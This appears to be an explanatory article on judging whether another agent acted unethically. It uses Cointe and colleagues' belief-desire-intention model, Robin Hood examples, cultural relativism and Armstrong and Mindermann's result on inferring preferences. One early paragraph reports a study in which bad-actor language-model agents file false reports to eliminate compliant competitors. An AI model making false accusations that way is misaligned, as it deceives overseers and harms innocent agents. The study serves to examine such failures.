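# Judging another agent unethical: telling wrongdoing from a difference in values or in the reading of the situation

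## What goes into a verdict that an agent acted unethically

An ethical verdict on another agent is a judgment that something it did was right or wrong. People make such judgments constantly, and for about a decade computer scientists have built programs that make them about other programs. The judge needs an understanding of the circumstances, a view of which acts are good or bad, and a way to decide when these considerations conflict. The other agent has its own version of each. The same act may therefore be judged unethical because the agent did wrong, or because the two agents understand the situation differently, value different things, or rank conflicting values differently.

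Much of the detailed work on this problem comes from research on multi-agent systems. Botti (2025), in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, adopts Wooldridge and Jennings's textbook definition of an agent as a computing system that acts flexibly and autonomously in some environment to meet its design objectives. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses a working definition of a multi-agent system as one with more than one agent, where what one agent does can change what another does or knows. Even two office assistants that edit the same calendar qualify. Researchers call a multi-agent system normative when norms (shared expectations about how agents should act) shape its members' behaviour. These norms need not be moral, as *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) points out, and can include a communication protocol.

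Agents that share an environment get in each other's way and also need each other's help, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) gives this as the reason they require norms. They need to judge one another for related reasons, one of which is cooperation. A fully ethical agent, if one could be built, would still have to work alongside agents that rank their principles differently or ignore ethics altogether, and *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) concludes that it must take this into account. Delegation makes judgment more important, because an agent that hands over a task also hands over authority and responsibility. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, expect economies of agents in which the delegate may serve some other user, with objectives that the delegator does not know.

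A verdict can also lead to punishment. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let language-model agents compete in three simulated environments and report each other for breaking norms. In the simplest version, any report removed its target and reduced all the target's later rewards to zero. Half the agents were bad actors, which filed false reports against competitors. In one set-up, these were models that the researchers had trained on bad advice and insecure code. In two of the three environments, the mechanism removed compliant agents nearly as fast as offenders. Even a baseless accusation can do harm, so it matters a good deal what a sincere and careful verdict would consist of.

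### Four stages from the world to a judgement

Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2016), in *Ethical Judgment of Agents' Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, divided judging into parts small enough to program. An agent uses their "ethical judgement process" both to choose its own acts and to judge those of other agents. They built the process on a belief-desire-intention architecture, a standard design in which an agent stores what it takes to be true, what it wants and what it has decided to do. Here "belief" and "desire" are names for stored data, and the model doesn't require the program to have an inner life.

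The process begins with awareness. A function called situation assessment takes in the state of the world and updates the agent's beliefs, B, and desires, D. Every later stage works from B and D without checking the world again, so a mistake here carries through to the verdict.

Evaluation comes next and does not yet involve ethics. Each act in the agent's repertoire has conditions and consequences. An act is feasible if its conditions hold according to B, and desired if the agent wants the act itself or one of its consequences. In the model's demonstration program, whose agents are Robin Hood and his companions, giving requires that the giver not be poor, and it makes the recipient rich. Robin Hood believes that he is not poor, so giving is feasible for him.

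The goodness process adds morality through the agent's values and moral rules. Each value is tied to the acts that support it in a given context. For example, giving to someone whom one believes to be poor supports generosity. Moral rules attach a label such as "moral" or "immoral" to an act or a value in a given situation. The paper's examples include "Killing a human is immoral" and "being honest with a liar is quite good". The process produces the set of moral acts, Am. *Models for ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017), a later report from the same project, defines Am as the acts that satisfy at least one moral rule. On that definition, an act that satisfies one rule belongs to Am even if it breaks another, or if the agent does not want to do it or cannot do it.

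The rightness process resolves the conflicts that this leaves. The agent holds a set of ethical principles, each of which is a test that an act passes or fails, given the agent's abilities, desires and morals. Kant's categorical imperative could be one. The agent also ranks its principles, because their results will sometimes conflict. A final function, judgement proper, combines the test results with the ranking and returns the set of rightful acts, Ar.

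### The murderer at the door

Cointe and colleagues illustrate the last stage with a well-known case. In 1797 Benjamin Constant complained of a "German philosopher" who held that lying to a murderer about a friend's hiding place would be a crime. Kant quoted the passage and replied to it in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797). According to Cambridge Blog's *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (2025), Constant had no grounds for attributing that view to Kant. The post also reprints an earlier version by an anonymous Kantian, in which the pursuer arrives with his sword drawn. The Kantian concludes that one not only may but must deny that the fugitive is in the room.

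In the version for agents, a fugitive hides in a host's house. A murderer asks the host where the fugitive is and threatens to kill the host if he does not cooperate. The host knows the answer. He has two moral rules, "prevent murders" and "don't lie", and one desire, to avoid trouble with the murderer. He can tell the truth, lie, or refuse to answer. Each option satisfies at least one of his moral rules, so all three belong to Am and the goodness process has not narrowed the choice.

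The host has three principles:

- P1: if an act is feasible and at least one moral rule or desire speaks for it, do it.
- P2: if at least one moral rule forbids an act, avoid it.
- P3: satisfy the doctrine of double effect.

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, governs acts that have both a good and an evil effect. It allows such an act only on four conditions. The act must be good or at least indifferent in itself; the agent must intend the good effect and not the evil one; the good must not come about by means of the evil; and there must be a proportionately grave reason for putting up with the evil. The test results are these:

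| Act | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | passes | fails | passes |
| Lie | passes | fails | fails |
| Refuse to answer | passes | passes | passes |

The host ranks P3 highest, then P2, then P1, and he breaks ties by moving down the list. P3 rules out the lie. Telling the truth and refusing to answer are still tied, so he turns to P2, which rules out telling the truth and leaves refusing as the rightful act.

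If the ranking is reversed, so that P1 comes first and P3 last, all three acts pass P1, P2 eliminates both the truth and the lie, and refusal wins again. Refusal would win under any of the six possible orders, since it is the only act that passes every test. The runner-up also stays the same. Telling the truth passes every test that lying passes, as well as P3, so a host who could not refuse would have to give his guest away, whichever principle he cared about most. The order matters only if the host drops the tie-break and looks at his top principle alone. Truth and refusal are then equally right if P3 is on top, which is a dilemma in the paper's sense, and all three acts are equally right if P1 is on top.

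So in this example the result depends on the entries in the table, and at least one of them is open to dispute. The murderer has threatened to kill a host who will not cooperate, so refusing may lead to the host's own murder. A host who took "prevent murders" to include that one would mark refusal as failing P2. Refusal and truth would then have identical rows, and no ranking could separate them.

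Rankings matter when acts trade one principle off against another, as Robin Hood's do. He believes that Paul is the only poor person. He wants to steal from the rich and to court Marian, and has no particular desire to give to anyone. He ranks a moral act that he does not desire above a desired act that merely breaks no moral rule, so his only rightful act is giving to Paul. If his ranking were reversed, the rightful acts would instead be courting Marian and stealing from Prince John or from Peter, with his beliefs, desires and morals unchanged.

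### How an act can be bad and still right

Cointe and colleagues call an agent's values and moral rules its theory of the good, which specifies which acts are morally good or bad in which situations. The agent's ethical principles and their ranking form its theory of the right, which determines what it should do given its morals, desires and abilities. The two theories can give different results for the same act. For example, when a starving orphan steals an apple from a supermarket, the theft is immoral under the theory of the good, despite the orphan's hunger. Yet some philosophers hold that taking the apple is acceptable, and a theory of the right can give that result by letting a desperate need outweigh a small theft. The theft is then in Ar but not in Am. Conversely, the lie to the murderer is in Am because it satisfies "prevent murders", but no ranking of the host's principles puts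 it in Ar.

Not everyone would describe the orphan's act as "bad but right". Aquinas held that theft is always wrong, and also that a starving man may take the bread he needs. He reconciled the two by denying that such taking is theft, so long as the owner does not need the thing herself. *Famine, Affluence, and Aquinas* defends this denial as the only way to accommodate a set of common intuitions about keeping and taking. The denial also avoids an objection that Aquinas lists in his own article, *Whether it is lawful to steal through stress of need?*, that nobody may do what is wicked in itself for the sake of a good end. The "bad but right" description is open to that objection. Both accounts let the orphan eat, but they differ on whether she did anything bad, so two judges could agree that her act was right and still disagree about whether it was moral.

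The boundary between good and right is also partly a modelling choice. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017) also divides ethical reasoning into four models, but different ones. The first represents events, the second tracks what causes what, and the last two model the Good and the Right. A flat duty such as "do not lie" belongs to the Right, because it binds whatever the consequences. Cointe and colleagues instead place this duty under the good, as a moral rule. The same lie by a host therefore violates the right in one framework and the good in the other. We have to choose a framework before we can say at which point two agents disagree.

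More recently, *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) treats norms as constraints, which conduct either meets or violates, and values as objectives, which conduct can promote to a greater or lesser degree. The process of Cointe and colleagues allows for degrees of goodness but not of rightfulness. An act is either in Ar or not, so a judge built on this model cannot call an act slightly unethical. Their paper lists this as a limitation.

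### The blind verdict

To judge another agent, an agent runs the same four stages it uses to decide its own actions and compares the result with what the other agent did. In the simplest case, the judge knows nothing about the other agent except the act, perhaps because the two cannot or do not want to communicate. The judge then has to rely entirely on its own beliefs, desires, values, moral rules and ranked principles. Cointe and colleagues call this blind ethical judgement and distinguish it from informed kinds, in which the judged agent's beliefs or principles replace some or all of the judge's.

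A blind verdict of "unethical" means that the observed act is not in the judge's own Ar. The judge can separately check the act against its own Am and find that it was not moral either. Both checks depend partly on the judge's own desires. Robin Hood's taste for robbing the rich is part of the standard by which he judges his companions, and by that standard he finds Little John unethical for giving to Peter.

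Language-model agents can reach such verdicts without a formal model. *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026) prompts an agent in a simulated society to judge the morality of another agent's conduct over the previous turn. The prompt includes the judging agent's default moral orientation, its existing relationships and levels of trust, and a list of the other agent's acts, each paired with the judging agent's subjective perception of it. The agent responds with a one- or two-sentence evaluation and one label for its attitude: approbatory, repressive or restorative. The prompt has no field for the other agent's beliefs or intentions.

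A blind judge has only compared an act with a list, so a blind verdict involves much less than blame. In the psychological model of blame that Boissier and colleagues adopt from Malle and co-workers, detecting a violation is only the first step. The judge then establishes that the agent caused it, whether the agent did so intentionally and, if so, for what reasons.

Ar is also short, because it holds only the highest-ranked acts, whereas the framework of Berreby and colleagues returns every permissible act. In the Robin Hood program, the judge needs no rule against an act to call it unethical. It does so by default when the act is not among those it finds rightful. Since giving to Paul is the only act Robin Hood finds rightful, he would judge a companion unethical whether the companion robbed Paul or stood still and waited.

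## Why the verdict alone cannot show its cause

*Ethics-Based Cooperation in Multi-agent Systems* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2020) describes a model in which an agent uses its accumulated verdicts on another agent to decide whether to trust it. *Building ethical collectives* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2018) gives the definitions. An act conforms ethically if it belongs to Ar, the judging agent's own set of rightful acts. The judge sorts everything it saw the other agent do during some period into two sets, EC+ for the acts that conform and EC− for those that do not.

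The judge can use these sets to work out how closely the other agent's conduct matches the judge's own ethics, but not why an act ended up in EC−. Boissier and colleagues state this limitation. The two agents may differ in their theory of the right, their theory of the good or their assessment of the situation, and the sets are the same in each case.

Checking each act against a single moral rule helps only a little. The judge can learn which of its own rules the act broke, but not whether the other agent holds that rule. A longer record has limits too. In one of the 2018 report's examples, Little John thinks it immoral to steal from the poor, and Friar Tuck thinks it immoral to steal from anyone. If Tuck steals nothing, his behavior fits both rules. Little John can count how often Tuck complies with a rule and guess that he holds it, but he can't tell from compliance alone that Tuck's rule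 is broader than his own. Even if he sees Tuck pass up a chance to rob a rich man, Tuck may have thought the man was poor.

### Five causes of one verdict

In the Robin Hood program, Robin believes that Paul is the only poor person, sees Little John give something to Peter, and judges Little John unethical. Robin's only evidence is this gift, and at least five different explanations fit it.

| Cause of the verdict | What might lie behind the gift to Peter |
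|---|---|
| Different situation assessment | Little John believes that Peter is poor and Paul is rich. |
| Different theory of the good | He agrees that Peter is not poor, but thinks that generosity to a friend is moral whatever the friend's means. |
| Different theory of the right | He agrees that a gift to Paul would be moral and a gift to Peter merely harmless, but his highest principle asks only that an act break no moral rule. |
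| Breach of his own standard | He shares Robin's beliefs and standard, knows that he should give to Paul, and gives to Peter anyway. |
| Error by the judge | Peter has lost his money and Robin has not heard, or Robin has mistaken the repayment of a debt for a gift. |

The program itself uses the first story. Boissier and colleagues list the first three causes. The other two have to be added because people sometimes fail to act on their own principles and programs have bugs. Their model leaves little room for a breach, since an ethical agent in it intends whatever its own principles recommend, and it assumes that the judge has computed the verdict correctly.

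The causes can also overlap. If Peter really is poor, then Little John's belief about him is correct, and the difference between the two men's beliefs is also Robin's error. The overlap arises because the list combines two questions, where the agents differ and who is at fault. Suppose Robin discovers that he and Little John differ only about how much money Peter has. Little John may have been right. He may have been wrong because Peter dressed in rags to fool him, or because he never bothered to look. They differ about the same fact in all three cases, but Little John seems to deserve reproach only if he never bothered to look. Even an agent that breaches its own standard is not necessarily at fault, because if the standard is cruel, the agent may do better by breaking it.

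The philosopher Richard Brandt draws a related distinction in *Ethical Relativism* (1967). He reports that philosophers consider it absurd that whatever someone thinks is right really is right for him. A different and much more popular view is that nobody can properly be condemned for doing what he sincerely believes is right, at least if he has thought about it with reasonable care. On that view, an act can be wrong even though the agent is blameless. Some philosophers go further and hold that two parties can disagree about morality without either being mistaken, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) calls faultless disagreement. Which agent's standard should decide fault is a separate dispute, and Robin can look for where the difference lies without taking a side in that dispute.

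### Infanticide and the killing of aged parents

The same ambiguity has long arisen in debates about moral relativism, where the disagreement is between whole societies rather than between Robin Hood and Little John. Brandt imagines one group that approves of children killing their parents at a certain age or stage of feebleness, and another that strongly disapproves. The first group may believe the killing is necessary for the parent's welfare in the afterlife. Both groups could then accept the same principle, that a child may treat a parent in whatever way the parent's long-run welfare requires. Brandt calls a disagreement "fundamental" only if it would survive perfect agreement about the properties of the thing in dispute, and this one might end if the groups agreed about how the killing affects the parent's afterlife.

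*The Challenge of Cultural Relativism* (Rachels and Rachels, 2019) discusses infanticide among the Arctic peoples whom outsiders called Eskimos. The explorer Knud Rasmussen reported meeting a woman who had borne 20 children and killed 10 of them at birth. Parents killed girls more often than boys, and families left feeble relatives out in the snow to die. Rachels and Rachels attribute the infanticide to living conditions. Food was scarce, mothers nursed each child for four years or longer, and a mother on the move could carry only one baby in her parka. The men did the hunting and often died young. One writer they quote estimated that, without female infanticide, an average group would have had about one and a half times as many women as food-producing men. Adoption was common, and parents killed a baby only as a last resort.

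These two cases have slightly different causes. Brandt's groups hold conflicting beliefs about what follows death. The Arctic parents and their critics need not have conflicting beliefs about anything. The critics may simply not know how the parents live, and may picture the act in a warm house with plenty of food, in which case the critics, who are the ones judging, have misread the situation.

Ragsdale (2003), in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, traces this argument to the psychologist Karl Duncker, who asked in 1939 whether a practice that two groups value differently has the same meaning for both. Duncker's example was interest on loans. In biblical times people mostly borrowed out of desperate need, and a lender who charged interest was exploiting them. Under capitalism people borrow to invest, and it seems fair that the lender should share in the profit. On Duncker's account, lending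 money has become a different act, and people have not changed their minds about usury. Ragsdale found something similar when he asked people to explain the words they had ranked in a standard survey of values. A person who ranked "equality" first meant something very different by it from a person who ranked it last. So the words two agents use for their values, and how they rank them, may not show how their values differ.

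Rachels and Rachels conclude that "Eskimo values were much like our own", but their evidence shows only that parents with familiar values could have acted this way under those conditions. Parents who cared less about newborns than their critics do could have acted the same way, perhaps with less reluctance. A critic who knew all about the parka and the hunting deaths might still object to putting the group's survival before a daughter's life, which would be a difference in the theory of the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that differing beliefs or circumstances remove an apparent moral disagreement only where they are the best explanation of it. It also notes that self-deception and weakness of will can hide a society's actual values from even the most objective observer. An observer misled in this way mistakes a violation of the society's values for an expression of them.

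Some researchers have looked for moral disagreements that differences in factual belief cannot explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) recounts that Brandt studied the Hopi people in the 1950s and found that some of their basic moral attitudes differed from those of white Americans in ways he thought non-moral beliefs could not explain. Other philosophers have disputed this. Brandt acknowledged that such research is difficult. To show that a disagreement is fundamental, a researcher has to find two people who ascribe identical properties to an act and still appraise it differently, and it is hard to know that one has found them. Theft, for example, may not be the same act in two societies with different systems of property. A researcher can word the question abstractly enough to remove such differences, but the person answering may then not understand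 it.

Writers disagree even about which disputes are about facts. Ragsdale treats abortion as a case of differing beliefs, because opponents generally believe that the fetus is fully human and supporters generally deny it. Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, reports the relativist reply that differing beliefs cannot explain many moral disagreements, such as the one over the moral status of the fetus. Ragsdale's classification puts this dispute in the situation assessment, while the relativist's puts it in the theory of the good. The two sides' views on abortion do not settle which classification is correct.

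### How beliefs and values trade off

A numerical example shows the ambiguity. Suppose Ada and Ben each walk past a man slumped on a bench, who may be ill or only asleep. Ada thinks there is a 0.2 chance that he needs help, and she values meeting the need at 10. Ben puts the chance at 0.8 but values meeting the need at only 2.5. Each expects a benefit of 2 from stopping, since 0.2 × 10 and 0.8 × 2.5 are both 2. Each puts the burden of stopping at 3, so both walk on.

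A judge who sees this might call them both callous, but that seems fair only to Ben. Ada cares four times as much as he does and has misread the situation, or perhaps read it correctly. To tell them apart, the judge can make the need certain, for example by having the man call out that he is ill. Ada now expects stopping to be worth 10, more than the 3 she would give up, so she stops. Ben expects it to be worth only 2.5, less than the 3 he would give up, so he still walks on.

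This test depends on several assumptions. Ada and Ben must both believe the man. His call must change only their estimates and not their values, though people may well care more about a need when they hear someone voice it. The cost must stay at 3, but it may change if the call draws a crowd and walking past becomes embarrassing. And both must decide by weighing expected benefits against costs. The judge cannot check any of these assumptions by watching them walk past the bench.

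Even if all the assumptions hold, another ambiguity remains. Suppose Cora also walks past. Like Ben, she thinks there is a 0.8 chance the man needs help. She values meeting the need at 4.75, but she dislikes intruding on people so much that she assigns a further loss of 9 to helping a man who turns out to be asleep.

| | Chance of need | Value of meeting it | Extra loss if he is asleep | Net expected value of stopping | Net value once the need is certain |
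|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | −1 | 7 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Cora | 0.8 | 4.75 | 9 | −1 | 1.75 |

Cora walks on at first and stops when the man calls out, as Ada does. But Cora thought help likely all along, so a judge would be wrong to take her change in behavior as proof that she had thought it unlikely.

Cora's numbers come from a general method behind what decision theorists call the problem of state-dependent utility. Let P(s) be the probability that an agent gives to a state of the world s, and U(s, a) the utility of doing act a in that state. The agent ranks acts by the sum of P(s) × U(s, a) over all states. Take any other probabilities Q(s) that are nonzero wherever P(s) is nonzero, and define new utilities V(s, a) = P(s) × U(s, a) / Q(s). Then Q(s) × V(s, a) equals P(s) × U(s, a) in every state, so the sums are equal for every act. An agent with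 Q and V therefore makes the same choices as one with P and U, and we cannot tell the two apart from any set of choices.

New evidence doesn't help the judge tell Ada from Cora either, if they agree on how likely the evidence is in each state. Bayes' rule multiplies both agents' probabilities by the same factors, so their rankings still match. The judge could tell them apart by getting both to put the chance of need at exactly 0.5, because Ada would then stop and Cora would not. But the judge would have to know that they had really adopted that number, and their beliefs are what the judge was trying to find out.

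Leonard Savage's 1954 method for deriving probabilities from preferences avoids the problem by assuming that an outcome is worth the same whatever state it occurs in. That assumption may be reasonable for a cash prize, but it fits moral values poorly. In the Robin Hood model, the worth of a gift depends on whether the recipient is poor, and most of the moral rules have this form.

### Any behaviour fits any goal

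Ada, Ben and Cora all reason without mistakes. Real agents make mistakes, and the ambiguity becomes much worse when the observer has to allow for them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves this for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches an agent, usually a human, and tries to infer the rewards the agent is pursuing.

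In their set-up, a human moves through an environment with a set of states, possible actions and known probabilities for where each action leads. A reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every action in every state. A policy π specifies what the human does in each state. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the human's rationality, biases and errors, including false beliefs. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π, which means that someone who pursued the goal R in the way p describes would behave as the human does.

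Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer that knows the environment and the human's complete policy, including what the human would do in situations that have never come up, so further observation could teach it nothing. They prove in Theorem 1 that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives, so the behaviour rules out no reward function. They also prove, in the theorem's second half, that any planner capable of producing π does so for at least one reward function.

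An observer that cannot identify a human's reward function can serve that human very badly. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent could have earned and the reward it did earn. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the observer does on the human's behalf, its regret would be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function it cannot rule out.

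### Why simplicity does not help

The planner in that proof is silly, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Scientists also face endless theories that fit their data, and Occam's razor usually disposes of the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing in question. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs, all compatible with π:

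- (p_π, 0). The planner p_π always returns π, and the reward is zero everywhere. This human wants nothing and acts by reflex.
- (p_g, R_π). The reward R_π is 1 for whatever π does in each state and 0 for anything else, and the "greedy" planner p_g picks the action with the highest immediate reward. This human is perfectly rational and wanted to do every single thing that they did.
- (−p_g, −R_π). The reward function has its sign reversed, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. This human is perfectly irrational and always does what they least want to do.

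All three degenerate pairs are at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function gives π, so a program for the pair needs only one short extra step to produce π, and a few more short steps to produce any of the three.

The same kind of argument applies to the pair we would consider correct. If we reverse the sign of its reward function and have its planner reverse it back before doing anything else, the new pair produces the same behaviour and is only a few symbols longer, but its goals are the opposite. We therefore cannot reliably use simplicity to distinguish a competent agent with good aims from an agent with terrible aims that always acts against them.

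These results hold only up to a constant that depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest possible description, so the theorems require a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not remove the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the correct pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. A realistic planner has to describe people's biases in detail, including the size of each effect. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, more so for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because the first two treat no act as a mistake and the third treats every act as one.

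Critics have objected to the claim that the correct pair is complex, which is only a conjecture. A degenerate pair contains the human policy, and the shortest way to write down that policy may be to write down the human's actual planner and reward function and apply the planner to the reward function. A search for simple explanations would then find the correct pair first. The objection is reasonable, but even if it succeeds, the descriptions of the correct pair and its sign-reversed version differ by only a few symbols, which is a weak basis for deciding whether someone is good or evil.

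A broader objection is that the argument proves too much. Any theory in physics also has an equivalent version that reverses a sign in one place and reverses it back in another, yet Occam's razor works well in physics. The difference seems to be the theory's purpose. A physicist who wants predictions can use either version, since both predict the same things, but an observer who wants to help a human has to separate out the reward function and act on it alone, and then its sign matters a great deal. The follow-up post *preferences as an instinctive stance* draws this contrast between treating something as an agent to predict it and doing so to find out what it wants.

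### What an observer has to assume

People constantly judge what others want and how sensibly they pursue it, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions. These are assumptions about the planner or the reward function that no amount of observed behaviour could establish, but that let an observer choose among the planner-reward pairs compatible with that behaviour. "People usually do not want to lose money" could be one. People share such assumptions only to a degree, since Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. An account of someone's motives is therefore also evidence about the person who gives it.

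They illustrate one way forward with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want money and expect to win because the odds favor her. Or she may be in love with Bob, expect to lose because he seems so confident, and call to flatter him by letting him win. Her call fits both reward functions, even though they are exact opposites.

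An observer who could read Alice's decision procedure might be able to tell whether she wants to win or lose. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half; in the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But this works only if the part labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, which is a further assumption. The observer could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice with a human, because we already make a huge number of normative assumptions about humans.

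Later research showed more exactly what an observer can infer if it assumes a particular planner. In 2021 Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Łukasz Szpruch studied agents that choose noisily, taking better actions more often but not always. Even an observer who knows that an agent chooses this way cannot identify its reward function from one policy in one environment. If the observer sees the agent pursue the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different rates of discounting the future, it can recover those rewards up to an added constant. In 2023 Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate showed that an observer who is even slightly wrong about the discount rate, or about the probabilities of where actions lead, can infer a reward function with a different optimal policy from the true one. An observer who misjudges what an agent expects its actions to lead to may therefore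 also misjudge its values.

### From rewards to moral verdicts

Most of the argument also applies to moral verdicts if we replace the reward function with an agent's beliefs and standard, and the planner with whatever process turns these into acts. Any record of acts is compatible with any standard, because the process could ignore the standard and produce those acts anyway. The sign reversal has a counterpart too. If we swap the labels "moral" and "immoral" in all of an agent's rules, and the agent reads each label as its opposite, its acts stay the same.

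The degenerate pairs also show why a breach is hard to detect. Under the greedy reading, Little John never breaks his own standard, because anything that looks like a lapse is something he values. Under another reading, he shares all of Robin's values and keeps failing to live up to them. Both readings fit everything he has done and ever will do. Robin usually has far less evidence than Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who knows the whole policy. Questioning Little John does not automatically help, because his answers are also behaviour and Robin has to assume they are sincere.

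Robin may be better placed than the theorem implies, because it allows for every conceivable planner, while the judge of an artificial agent sometimes knows how its designers built it. If Robin knows that Little John runs the same four-stage process as he does, he can rule out the readings on which Little John wants nothing or does everything backwards. He still cannot tell from the gift whether Little John thinks Peter is poor or thinks that friends deserve presents.

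If Robin only needs to predict whether Little John will give to Peter again under the same conditions, he can rely on the record without knowing the cause. But to correct Little John, Robin has to know whether to tell him about Peter's finances or argue with him about generosity.

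## Re-judging the act with the other agent's beliefs and principles

If Robin knew what Little John believes and values, he could look for the cause of his own verdict by replacing one component of his judgement, such as his beliefs or his moral rules, with Little John's and checking whether his verdict on the gift changed. Cointe and colleagues build this ability into their model and compare it to theory of mind, the human ability to put oneself in another's place. It adds little to the model, since the judge can apply its existing judgement process to someone else's beliefs, desires, moral rules and principles.

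### Blind, partially informed and fully informed judgement

The fully informed judge, at the opposite extreme from the blind judge, has everything that the judged agent used in its reasoning. Cointe and colleagues place three kinds of partially informed judge between these extremes, one for each point on which the two agents may differ.

| Kind of judgement | What the judge takes from the judged agent | What the result can show |
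|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing but the act | Whether the act is right by the judge's own beliefs and standard |
| Situation-aware | Beliefs, desires and available acts | Whether the judge's standard approves the act in the other agent's situation |
| Theory-of-good-aware | Values, moral rules and available acts | Whether the act is moral by the other agent's rules, and whether those rules contradict the judge's |
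| Theory-of-right-aware | Ethical principles and their ranking | Whether the two agents' ways of settling conflicts pick out the same rightful acts |
| Fully informed | All of these | Whether the act conforms to the other agent's own standard |

Whether an act is right depends on the alternatives, so the judge needs to know which other acts were available to the agent. *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d'un agent BDI* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017) returns to the starving orphan who takes an apple, and adds that the theft stops being right if she could have got the apple honestly. A judge who wrongly believes she had another way to eat will condemn her, even if they agree on every moral rule.

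Desires less clearly belong with the situation. In a simplified example, Boissier and colleagues give Robin a single principle, that an act is rightful only if it is feasible, he desires it, and at least one rule calls it moral. Giving to a poor peasant qualifies, because Robin wants to give to the poor. But if Robin judges a companion who has no such wish, and uses the companion's desires in place of his own, giving is no longer rightful. Robin then can't say that the companion ought to have given, because the companion's indifference counts as part of his situation. To tell whether an agent misread the facts or wanted the wrong things, a judge should therefore swap beliefs and desires separately. In the cases below, Robin and Little John have the same desires, so only beliefs change.

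Judging by another agent's theory of the good is useful when agents have different duties. Someone outside the medical profession can ask whether a physician followed the medical code. The judge needs the list of acts here too, since a moral rule can refer to a particular act.

The judge learns less about the theory of the right when the results match. Both agents' principles may produce the same set of rightful acts in this context but different sets in the next. The host who faces a murderer at his door refuses to answer under all six rankings of his principles, so the judge cannot tell from his refusal which ranking he holds.

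A fully informed judgement tests whether an agent lives up to its own standard. The French article by Cointe and colleagues describes a slightly different use, which is to check conduct against an ethics that the agent has publicly declared. The two tests can give different results when an agent declares one ethics but holds another, since it may violate the declared ethics while doing what it thinks is right.

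### Little John's gift, judged again

In the Robin Hood program, Robin evaluates eleven acts against six ranked principles. The highest principle requires an act to be feasible, desired and moral, and no act passes. Only giving to Paul passes the second, which favours duty. The program stops at the first principle that at least one act passes, so Robin's blind verdict on the gift to Peter is "unethical".

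Robin now replaces his beliefs with Little John's, according to which Peter is poor and Paul is rich. He keeps his own rule that generosity to the poor is moral, but the rule now applies to Peter. Giving to Peter becomes the only act that passes the second principle, and the verdict changes to "ethical". Robin's values and their ranking haven't changed, so the difference in belief is enough to explain the first verdict. He still has to find out how much money Peter has.

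Cointe and colleagues run only this case. They also describe a fully informed run but report no verdict for it. The next three cases apply their procedure to other possible causes and are not in their paper.

Suppose first that the cause is a difference in moral rules. Little John agrees that Paul is poor and Peter is rich, but he also has a rule that generosity to a friend is moral however rich the friend is. Both Robin and Little John know that Peter is Little John's friend. Their beliefs are the same, so swapping them changes nothing. When Robin judges by Little John's moral rules, gifts to Paul and to Peter are both moral, both pass the second principle, and the verdict becomes "ethical".

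Next, suppose that the men share their beliefs and moral rules and differ only in how they rank their principles. Little John ranks first a principle that Robin ranks fifth. An act satisfies this principle if it breaks no moral rule and doesn't go against the agent's desires. All eleven acts satisfy it, so under Little John's ranking the gift to Peter is rightful, but so are waiting and robbing Marian. Robin can now see why Little John considered the gift permissible, but not why he chose it, since the other ten acts were permissible too.

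Finally, suppose Little John shares Robin's beliefs, rules and ranking, and gives to Peter anyway. No swap changes the verdict, because each one replaces a component with an identical copy. The fully informed verdict is "unethical" by Little John's own standard, so he has breached it. Before accepting this, Robin should check that he described the act correctly. If Little John was repaying a debt, every run would have judged a gift that never took place, and the results would look the same as for a breach.

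### The eight combinations

Each of the three components can come from Robin or from Little John, which makes eight possible judgements. Cointe and colleagues define the blind judgement, the three single swaps and the full swap. They allow for swapping two components in passing, when they say that a judge who uses another agent's theory of the right may or may not also share its situation and its theory of the good. Running all eight judgements and inferring the cause from the pattern of results extends the published model.

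The table shows the verdict on the gift to Peter in the four cases above and in two more, where Little John differs from Robin in both his beliefs and his moral rules. U stands for unethical and E for ethical.

| Taken from Little John | Belief differs | Moral rule differs | Ranking differs | Breach | Both differences needed | Either difference enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (blind) | U | U | U | U | U | U |
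| Beliefs | E | U | U | U | U | E |
| Moral rules | U | E | U | U | U | E |
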